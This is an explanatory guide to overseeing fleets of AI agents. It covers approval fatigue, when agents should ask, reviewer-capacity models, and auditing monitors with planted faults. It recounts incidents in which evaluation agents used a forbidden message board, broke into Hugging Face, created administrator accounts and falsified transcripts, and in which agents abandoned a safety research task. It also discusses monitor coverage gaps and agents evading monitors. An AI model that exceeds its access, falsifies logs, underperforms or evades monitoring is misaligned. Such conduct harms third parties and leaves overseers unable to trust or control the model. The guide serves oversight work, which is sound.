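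## Deciding when an agent should interrupt a person

A policy engine can pause an agent until a person decides what it may do. Monitors and agents also send requests to the operator, and each request takes time the operator may need for another agent. Sorting these interruptions into approvals, questions and alarms helps because each type needs different handling when nobody replies.

| | Approval | Question | Alarm |
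|---|---|---|---|
| What the person provides | Permission for one action | A fact or a preference | A response to something that has already gone wrong |
| Example | May I delete these 14 branches? | Do we refund postage? | The shop has refunded order 5121 twice |
| In the meantime | The action waits | The agent does other work or looks for the answer | The layer has already paused the agent's payments |
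| If nobody replies | The action does not happen | The task finishes late | The pause stays in force |

An agent should never treat a person's silence as approval. An alarm should also not depend on the person replying quickly or reading it carefully. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 100 developers who worked with coding agents. Of them, 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor displayed a warning.

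### Going ahead, asking or stopping

Before an action, four things matter: whether anyone can undo it, what an error would cost, how likely an error is, and what it costs to interrupt someone. A simple rule combines them:

1. Stop if a rule forbids the action, if a safety check has failed, or if continuing would add to damage already under way.
2. Otherwise, try to remove the doubt cheaply, for instance by reading a record or working on a copy.
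3. If doubt remains, ask when p × L × c is greater than A. If it is smaller, go ahead.

Here p is the probability that the action is wrong, and c is the probability that the person would notice the error. L is the loss that remains after people have undone what they can, and A is the loss from the interruption, including the time the person needs to get back to other work.

The table applies the rule to four actions from Anthropic's account of auto mode, the Claude Code setting in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks actions. The figures are invented, with an interruption costing €5 and a careful reviewer catching 80% of errors.

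| Action | p | L | Loss that asking prevents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | 10% | €2 | €0.16 | Go ahead |
| Delete branches on the shared server after the request "clean up old branches" | 20% | €2,000 | €320 | Ask |
| Cancel the job with the most similar name after the request "cancel my job" | 10% | €300 | €24 | Ask |
| Retry a failed deployment with the safety check switched off | – | – | – | Stop |

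A wrong edit does little harm because version control can restore the file. An agent should ask before deleting branches, since they may contain colleagues' work and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. If a user asks an agent to cancel a job without saying which one, the agent should check who owns the running jobs before asking. If only one belongs to the user, the agent can cancel it.

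The deployment is different because the failed check is evidence of a fault. Someone who sees only "Deploy anyway?" can't answer sensibly without finding out why the check failed. The agent should stop and report the failure to whoever is responsible for the check.

Nobody will know p and L exactly, but an estimate that is wrong by a factor of four would not change any of these decisions.

Auto mode allows edits inside the project and blocks the other three actions. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. Claude Code interrupts the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In tests of an early version, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. It also allowed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to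 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, "clean up the PR" does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. An approval should therefore name the action and its target.

### Approval gates and approval fatigue

An approval gate gives no protection if the person approves requests without reading them, a habit called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one.

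Testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers caught only six of the 116 that auto mode missed. Together they would have blocked 943 commands, or 89.6% of the total. Human review of this quality adds almost nothing to a good automatic check.

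It also changes the calculation for the cancelled job. If c is 13.6% instead of 80%, asking prevents an expected loss of about €4, which is less than the €5 cost of the interruption. Going ahead without asking is still unsafe, because the expected loss from a wrong cancellation remains €30. The organisation needs a better check, or few enough requests that someone reads them.

The exact figures warrant caution. Anthropic was testing its own product and announced in the same article that the product would become the default for most individual and team plans. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have cared less than engineers would at work. Those who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

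In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone doesn't prove inattention, because most commands are harmless. But the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they do object when asked about a choice they have an opinion on. Reviewing one plan before the work starts is probably a better use of attention than approving 50 commands during the work, though a plan can't show what the agent will actually do.

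Too many prompts can also lead people to turn off permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions start with these checks bypassed. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

### The case that agents push people out of oversight

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the problem goes beyond approval fatigue because using agents weakens the attention, skill and awareness that oversight requires. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper reviews other people's research and reports no new data, so it helps to separate what that research supports from what they infer.

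| Step in the case | Support |
|---|---|
| People approve requests without close attention | User reports, and research on people's tendency to accept automated suggestions |
| People who rely on automation lose skill and awareness | Studies from several fields, self-reports, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with language models |
| Developers judge agents by shortcuts | A study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to its actions and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests |
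| Overseeing agents causes the same losses | Inference from the research above |
| Training on careless approvals makes agents harder to oversee | Argument only |

The inference is plausible, but much of the research is on people who used AI to do a task rather than people who oversaw an agent. An engineer who supervises agents may lose skill because she no longer writes code, rather than because she reviews it. In that case, regular practice without an agent would help, but asking her for fewer approvals would not.

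The last step is a feedback loop. A tired operator approves quickly, and the developer counts the approval as success. Training then rewards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, so the next operator reads even less. This can happen without anyone intending it, but only if the developer trains on approvals. Mitchell and colleagues note that developers are moving from human feedback to feedback from AI models, and see this as a further loss of human correction. That shift would also weaken the feedback loop, since a tired operator's approvals would have less influence on training. A developer could look for the loop by checking whether approved work contains more faults over time.

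They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while keeping track of the whole plan. This difference is a good reason to expect that people will find it harder to adapt, but it does not show that they can't.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several remedies that affect how an agent should interrupt. An agent can present a completed piece of work all at once instead of asking about each edit. For an important decision, the operator can record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence it. This makes each interruption longer, so it suits a few serious approvals a day and not hundreds of small ones. Someone who benefits from an approval should not give it. Mitchell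 and colleagues did not test these remedies on people who oversee agents.

### A reviewer who tires

If reviewers tire, each extra request makes the next decision worse. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models the effect. An automatic guard gives each action a risk score, sends those above a threshold to a reviewer and lets the rest run. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action is

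r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where n is the number of requests so far and C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action among the first 25 requests. The chance falls to 80% at the 35th request and to 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan applied this formula to 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, including many deliberately hard cases.

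| Capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

As the guard sends more actions to the reviewer, safety rises at first because the reviewer sees dangerous actions that would otherwise run. Once the share sent passes the safest level, safety falls because requests about harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention. Under Turan's assumed costs, sending almost everything was the cheapest policy for a reviewer who never tires.

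This result comes from a model and still needs a human study, as Turan acknowledges. The rise and fall follows from the assumption that reviewers get worse with each request beyond their capacity, and nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers. The drop from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers matches the curve's direction but not its starting point, because the model assumes a fresh reviewer is perfect. It also assumes the reviewer takes no breaks.

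The safest share for a real fleet would presumably be far lower than those in the table, so the table's shares are not targets. Two thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous enough to need approval or a block, whereas almost everything an ordinary fleet does is harmless.

In the model, an attacker could also exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends 26%, the reviewer catches the attack until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions. Limiting how many requests each agent can send would make this attack harder, and the layer could treat a surge of requests as a warning sign.

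### When an agent should ask for clarification

An agent with a question, unlike one that needs approval, may be able to find the answer itself. In the refund case, the agent needed to know whether the shop refunds postage. It could ask the operator, search the shop's terms, or continue with the parts of the task that don't depend on the answer.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that face this choice and share one person who can answer their questions. In each period, an agent can make one search or do one unit of other work. It can continue doing either after asking a question, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The person is available only in some periods and answers at most one question at a time. Delays, searches, questions and answers each carry a penalty, and a central controller tries to keep the total low.

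Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the answer. After k failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

q(k) = p × α × (1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p × (1 − α)^k)

Here p is the initial probability that the answer is in the records, and α is the chance that one search finds it if it is there. If p is 60% and α is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. If all earlier searches have failed, the second has a 21% chance and the sixth only 2%.

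The main result is that no ranking that scores each question separately is always best. Suppose agent A has an urgent question and a 75% chance of finding the answer itself, while agent B has a less urgent question and only a 10% chance of finding its answer. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. But if agent C joins with the least urgent question, which only the person can answer, the person should answer B first, because A will probably find its own answer and leave the person free for C.

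An agent with other work to do may also do better to ask sooner, because the person can answer while the agent works, whereas a search would take time from that work. The refund agent should probably ask about postage at once and continue with orders that have two vouchers. For the same reason, a team should not judge its agents by how rarely they ask.

Wang and colleagues propose a coordination policy that calculates the lowest possible cost for each task alone and for each pair of tasks that share the person, then uses these costs to choose each agent's next action. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum. Its cost was 18% lower than with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% lower than with searching once before asking, and 31% lower than with asking in random order.

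Most of this saving is possible without coordination. A policy that weighed searching against asking for each agent separately came within 1.2% of the optimum on average. Coordination matters more in large fleets. With 48 tasks, the coordinated policy saved 12% compared with the policy that treated each agent separately.

In another test, language models chose suppliers for purchases while a script played the person. When searches were expensive, coordination saved 11% on average if the person was available a quarter of the time, but nothing if the person was always available. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely.

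In the model, every answer and every successful search is correct. A real agent might find an outdated returns policy and withdraw a question it should have kept. Real operators also tend to answer several questions in one sitting, so it would help if agents had their questions ready by then.

### Oversight by intervention

An operator can also let agents run and step in only when something looks wrong. Experienced users of Claude Code had shifted towards this approach in Anthropic's February 2026 study, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

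| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approves everything automatically | about 20% | over 40% |
| Work steps that the user interrupts | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic's explanation is that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each action beforehand, while experienced users step in when something goes wrong. This is reasonable, and it suggests that people who use automatic approval may still be paying attention.

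But the figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors. A new user can refuse an action at the prompt, while someone who approves everything automatically has to interrupt the agent to object. Some of the rise in interruptions may therefore be objections that users would once have made by refusing an action. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, and people who had bad results early on may never have become experienced users.

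People interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and because it was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the 32% share also holds for experienced users, they correct Claude or add context in about 3% of steps, but nobody knows how many steps needed either.

Half of Claude's work steps lasted less than about 45 seconds, so a person has a better chance of stopping a slow drift away from the goal than a single harmful action.

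On complex tasks, Claude also paused to ask a question more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. These questions are useful, but they depend on the agent recognising its own uncertainty, so an agent that is confident but wrong, like the one at PocketOS, won't ask.

### Two interfaces tested with users

To step in at the right moment, an operator has to find the right agent and quickly understand what it has done. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better display helps with understanding. The display shows each agent at a desk in a cartoon office. Each desk gives access to a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline, its files and a detailed log.

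Eight participants answered questions about recorded runs in which agents had trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions. Each participant used AgentGUI for one run and the agent software's own dashboard for another, with 14 or 15 questions per run.

| | AgentGUI | Standard dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per question | 90 seconds | 145 seconds |
| Correct answers | 93% | 80% |

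Participants also reported less mental effort and frustration. Speed improved most clearly on questions about where the agent had spent its time and what files it had produced. One participant's score of 50% on the standard dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the group was small and fairly uniform, and that nobody had to steer a live agent. The questions also told participants what to look for, which a real operator often doesn't know.

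ParallelPilot does more to help people manage several agents at once. It plans which tasks can run at the same time, keeps a summary of each session, and shows on a dashboard which agents are working, finished or waiting for an answer. Long and colleagues tested it with 16 developers, who spent up to 20 minutes on six small tasks with ParallelPilot and up to 20 minutes on six comparable tasks without it.

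| | With ParallelPilot | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, out of 6 | 5.69 | 4.19 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.445 | 0.272 |
| Most agents in use at once | 3.25 | 2.31 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 6.19 | 3.63 |
| "I felt in control" (1–7) | 4.31 | 3.94 |
| "My interventions redirected the agent" (1–7) | 4.13 | 3.94 |

Developers completed 63% more tasks per minute, but the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. They became much better at noticing that an agent needed them, but did not feel clearly better able to correct it.

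The test also left out much of an operator's work, because nobody had to review or merge code. Review time can limit how many agents one person can supervise more than anything a dashboard shows, so a gain of one agent in this test might not hold in practice. All participants worked at the company where most of the researchers were based, and most had little experience with parallel agents. They also watched a short training video before using ParallelPilot, which may have helped as much as the software. One of the two participants who did not prefer ParallelPilot worried about giving up control and found they thought less hard.

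### What an operator's screen should show first

Developers interviewed by Long and colleagues said they stepped in when an agent had finished, needed clarification, hit an error or taken unexpectedly long. They were most likely to miss errors and requests for clarification, the two events that needed an immediate response. If a screen lists agents by name or start time, the operator has to search for the ones that have hit an error or need clarification.

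The screen should instead put first whatever will do the most damage if it waits. At the invented online shop, it might look like this:

| Position | What the operator sees | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Alarm | The refund agent has refunded order 5121 twice. The layer paused its payments at 14:18. | Check the payments; keep or lift the pause |
| 2. Approval | Delete 14 branches from the shared server? Three contain work that exists nowhere else. | Approve or refuse each branch |
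| 3. Question | Do we refund postage on partial returns? The agent has about 20 minutes of other work left. | Answer now or later |
| 4. Possible fault | A test run that usually takes 3 minutes has taken 12. | Open the test log |
| 5. Finished work | The spelling corrections on the help pages have passed their checks. | Review a sample |

Agents that are working normally can be shown as just a count at the bottom. The order of the categories isn't fixed, since a question that holds up an urgent repair should come before an approval that can wait until tomorrow. Sorting by how much harm a delay would do won't always give the best order, as the case of agents A, B and C shows, but a simple order is probably good enough for a small fleet.

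Each line should state the exact action or question, what happens if nobody replies, and what the agent has already checked. It should also link to the code change, log entry or payment record behind it. The ParallelPilot results suggest this link matters, because knowing that an agent needed help did not clearly make developers feel more able to give it.

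## Testing whether the supervisory layer works

An operator's screen shows only what the supervisory layer has detected. To find what it misses, someone has to test it on cases with known answers. The table gives six steps for this audit. Listing the agents comes first because nobody can measure coverage of an agent they don't know about.

| Step | What the auditor does | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
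| 1. List the agents | Compares the register with bills, credentials and network logs | An unregistered agent is at work |
| 2. Measure coverage | Divides the actions each check examined by the actions the tools logged | A check examined nothing on one route |
| 3. Plant known faults | Feeds in faults and counts how many reach a person | Faults disappear between two stages |
| 4. Time the response | Notes when the fault occurred, when an alert went out and when someone acted | An alert waits for days |
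| 5. Rehearse stopping and restoring | Stops a test group and restores a backup | A subagent keeps working, or data is missing |
| 6. Re-examine closed cases | Gives a sample to a second person | The two reviewers disagree |

### Listing agents and measuring coverage

A register contains only the agents that somebody registered, so the auditor needs a second list from another source, such as the model provider's bill. Suppose the register has 90 agents and the bill has 80, with 72 on both. The two lists then contain 98 different agents. The bill includes 72 of the 90 registered agents, or 80%. If it also includes 80% of all agents, there are 100 in total, so two are on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because agents that engineers run from personal accounts are likely to be missing from both lists.

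*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes AI labs where one monitor covers almost all internal coding traffic. The traffic it misses is mostly in custom-built or local setups, so an auditor should look there first.

Each check needs a separate coverage figure for each kind of work. A monitor that reads 98% of a fleet's actions may still read none of the refund agent's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that METR found in a pilot assessment that Anthropic's internal monitoring did not cover traffic outside Claude Code and missed all subagent calls. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most capable agents and is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

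A gap in monitoring coverage also makes incidents harder to investigate. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, a commentary on a personal blog, describes an agent outside offline monitoring that deleted a large number of tasks. The team could not work out why because it had no logs of the agent's actions.

### A classifier that did not run for eleven months

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 describes a check that failed without anyone noticing. The company uses classifiers to stop its models from helping build biological weapons, and first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on any traffic from the company's human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and produced around 133 million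 exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no flags, just as they would have if every contractor had behaved perfectly. Anthropic's previous risk report, published in February while the gap was open, had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

The platforms handled roughly 400,000 exchanges a day. A count of the exchanges the classifier examined would have been zero from the first day. A dashboard should therefore show the number of cases examined next to the number flagged, and raise an alarm if the number examined falls to zero while traffic continues. Turning off blocking should not also turn off the log.

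After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served harmful as well as harmless purposes.

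This is fairly reassuring, but staff read only what Sonnet 5 had flagged, so they could not have found misuse that it missed. Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed.

### Planting known faults

A planted fault shows whether a check is running and whether it works. For the online shop, an auditor might use these:

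| Planted fault | What it tests |
|---|---|
| An agent requests the live payment database | The policy engine |
| A refund patch is wrong for orders with six items | The output checks |
| A summary reports a test run that the test server never logged | The comparison with independent records |
| A stored note says that refunds under €50 need no receipt | The rules for shared memory |
| Three agents together make a table of invented customers public | The monitor that looks across the fleet |
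| Someone switches off the trace for one agent | The alarm for lost coverage |

The planted faults should use invented customers and copies of real systems, so that a missed one does no harm. Reviewers shouldn't know which cases are planted, because they would read those more carefully. The auditor keeps the list of planted cases where neither agents nor monitors can read it, and after the test removes any planted notes from memory before other agents rely on them. The test also needs some harmless cases that look suspicious, because otherwise a monitor could pass by flagging everything.

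Each test fault should enter the supervisory layer at the same point as real work. Suppose the first monitor flags 57 of 60 faults, a second stage passes on 40 of these, and reviewers recognise 30 as serious. The layer as a whole has caught half the faults, even though the first monitor caught 95%.

Planting one fault a day on each route is enough to show that a check is still running. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, this would probably have exposed the setting within a day. OpenAI is adding automatic probes that regularly test its controls, because production systems change quickly and several seemingly unrelated changes can combine to open a gap.

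### What a clean test proves

Estimating how often the layer misses a fault takes a larger batch. If it misses a share m of faults, the chance that it catches all n planted faults is

(1 − m)^n

provided that the faults are independent. With m at 5% and 60 faults, this is 0.95^60, or 4.6%. A layer that misses 5% or more would therefore pass such a test less than once in 20 times. An auditor who sees no misses in 60 can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%.

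For any other number of faults n, the auditor solves (1 − m)^n = 0.05 for m. When m is small, it is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Planted faults, none missed | 3/n | Exact upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 26% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The auditor has to choose the number of faults before the test starts. If the layer misses one of 60 faults, the upper bound rises to 7.7%, and a test that allows for one miss needs 93 faults to support the 5% claim. If the auditor repairs the monitor after a miss, the repaired monitor has to be tested on a new set of faults, because leaving the missed fault out of the original count would make the result meaningless.

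A good layer can easily fail this test. One that misses only 1% of faults has a 45% chance of missing at least one of 60. A single miss is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the layer is poor.

The faults also have to differ. Sixty versions of the same deletion command may all pass or fail for the same reason, in which case they provide little more evidence than one test. With ten faults of each of six kinds, the 5% claim holds for that mixture. For any one kind, the auditor has only ten clean results, and the miss rate could be as high as 26%.

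Above all, the result applies only to faults like the ones planted. Anthropic once relied partly on a unique string of text to keep certain published conversations out of its training data. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report*, people had copied the conversations before the string was added, and the filter did not recognise those copies. The filter could have passed a test that used only pages with the string and still let the unmarked copies through. Similarly, a monitor that catches 60 clumsy thefts of data may miss an agent that hides what it is doing.

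### What GovAI wants companies to report

Anthropic and OpenAI already use planted faults to test the offline monitors that watch their internal agents. They call them synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain harmful actions that a model working against its developer might take. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from a research organisation that studies AI governance, asks companies to report four figures:

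- the share of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer
- the share of those that the reviewer escalates
- the time between an attack and its detection

It also asks that the attacks resemble those a real model might attempt, because otherwise the second and third figures mean little.

Multiplying the first three figures estimates the share of similar attacks a company would catch, which can be much lower than any one of the figures. If a company monitors 95% of its agents' output, 60% of the attacks reach a person, and reviewers escalate 80% of those, the company would catch about 46%.

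Outsiders can't yet make this calculation. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters may discard some of the flagged attacks before a person sees them. OpenAI says its monitor flags everything that employees flagged independently. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about its offline monitoring.

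Even if outsiders had all the figures, they would depend on the company to write realistic attacks and count the results honestly. They could check the arithmetic and compare years, but to verify the figures they would need access to the attacks and the monitoring system. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that assessors working inside a company could test whether agents can route their own traffic around the monitors, and whether the monitors detect behaviour that agents try to conceal.

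### Timing detection and response

The auditor should time three intervals separately: from the fault to the first alert, from the alert to a correct judgement, and from that judgement to the moment the agents stop.

In the Hugging Face incident, the second interval was the longest. OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations with agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The dates below come from OpenAI's August 2026 report.

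| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in an evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal service. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
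| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. |
| 19 July | OpenAI received another alert, which at first seemed unrelated. |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the incident, told Hugging Face and began to contain them. |

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Responders knew that the agents were using a message board, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not learn why this mattered. OpenAI took 23 days from the alert to recognise what its agents were doing, by which time the attack had been over for a week. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early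 signals could have triggered an earlier response.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that the monitors OpenAI uses to read its models' reasoning did not run on these evaluations. But alerts from those monitors would not necessarily have helped if staff had judged them as they judged the June alert.

In June, the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. It aims to notify them within 30 minutes after monitors flag concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also developing software to end an evaluation when nobody answers.

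This rule will interrupt some good work, and people may start to dismiss alerts too quickly if there are many. An auditor can test the rule by planting an ambiguous alert at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long it takes someone to pause the agents. An easy alert on a weekday morning would be a much weaker test.

Outside evidence supports only part of this account. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call often unreliable, because there was so much text. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Their figures still provide independent support for the scale of the incident, but their remit did not include OpenAI's response, so the only source for the missed alerts is the company's own report.

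The two reports also differ on how far the records can be trusted. METR says agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that a recorded command differed from the one the agent ran, though all the cases it saw were small. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors see. This is another reason to collect logs from the tools themselves, and one of the planted faults should be a transcript that disagrees with those logs.

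### Rehearsing a stop and a restoration

*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) says that controls must stop unsafe activity without waiting for the agent to respond, and must keep working if the agent changes its behaviour to evade monitoring. Asking an agent to finish during a rehearsal does not test either requirement.

In a better rehearsal, a harmless test agent starts a subagent and a script, and schedules a job for that night. The operator on duty then stops the whole group. The auditor measures how long it takes until the tools reject every request, and checks the next morning that the scheduled job did not run. If each of 100 agents makes a tool call every ten seconds, a stop that takes five minutes lets through 3,000 calls, and even a stop within ten seconds would have been too late for PocketOS.

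The operator also has to find everything that belongs to the group. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind most of the attack. On 29 July, the company shut down another version from the same family, which it had since found. Its responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. An auditor can include this in the rehearsal by having the test agent create an account and checking whether the stop disables it. OpenAI is now developing tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, type of agent or task.

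In the second half of the rehearsal, the auditor restores a backup to a separate system and measures how much data is missing and how long the work takes. If the online shop makes a backup at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes the database at 5 p.m., the shop loses 15 hours of orders. If restoration takes four hours, the shop can't take new orders until 9 p.m. The auditor should compare some restored orders with the payment service's records, because a backup can load without errors and still lack a table. The agents then restart from their stored logs, and the auditor checks that none of them repeats a refund.

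Someone also has to decide when work may resume. OpenAI restarted its evaluations two days after it took the compromised service offline, and a day later agents had set up a new message board. Before a restart, the operator should again plant the fault that led to the stop and check that the supervisory layer catches it. In July, that would have meant testing whether agents could still exchange messages by any route, because blocking the earlier one was not enough.

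### Re-examining closed cases

A second person should review cases like the alert of 27 June, where someone investigated, found a plausible explanation and decided that the run could continue. The second reviewer should receive the original records without the first verdict, since it is easy to agree with a conclusion one has already read. They also need the authority to reopen the case.

The sample should include cases that automatic stages dismissed and runs that no check flagged. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* describes several agents that shared a notebook while working on a safety research task. One had concerns about the task, decided to stop looking for new techniques and wrote this in the notebook. Others followed its example. Their automatic scores looked normal, so a second reviewer who looked only at flagged cases would have missed the problem. People noticed only three days later,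 when slow progress led someone to read the notebook.

The 3/n rule also applies to a random sample of closed cases. If a second reviewer reads 60 out of 1,000 and finds no mistakes, up to 50 of the 1,000 may still be wrong. Anthropic's staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts from its testing exercises, so up to about a tenth of the transcripts could still contain misuse. It is therefore safer to reread every closed case that involves payments, permissions or contact between agents, and to sample the rest.

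Discovering a new kind of fault is another reason to reopen old cases. On 23 July, Anthropic began rereading transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations, found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. The earliest incident it identified dated from April, so the evidence had been available for about three months.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and reported three incidents. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar asked which period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether the company could now confirm that there were no other incidents. To answer the second question, Anthropic would need to know how many runs it left out and how often its review misses an incident. It could estimate the miss rate by planting known incidents among the old transcripts and repeating the review.
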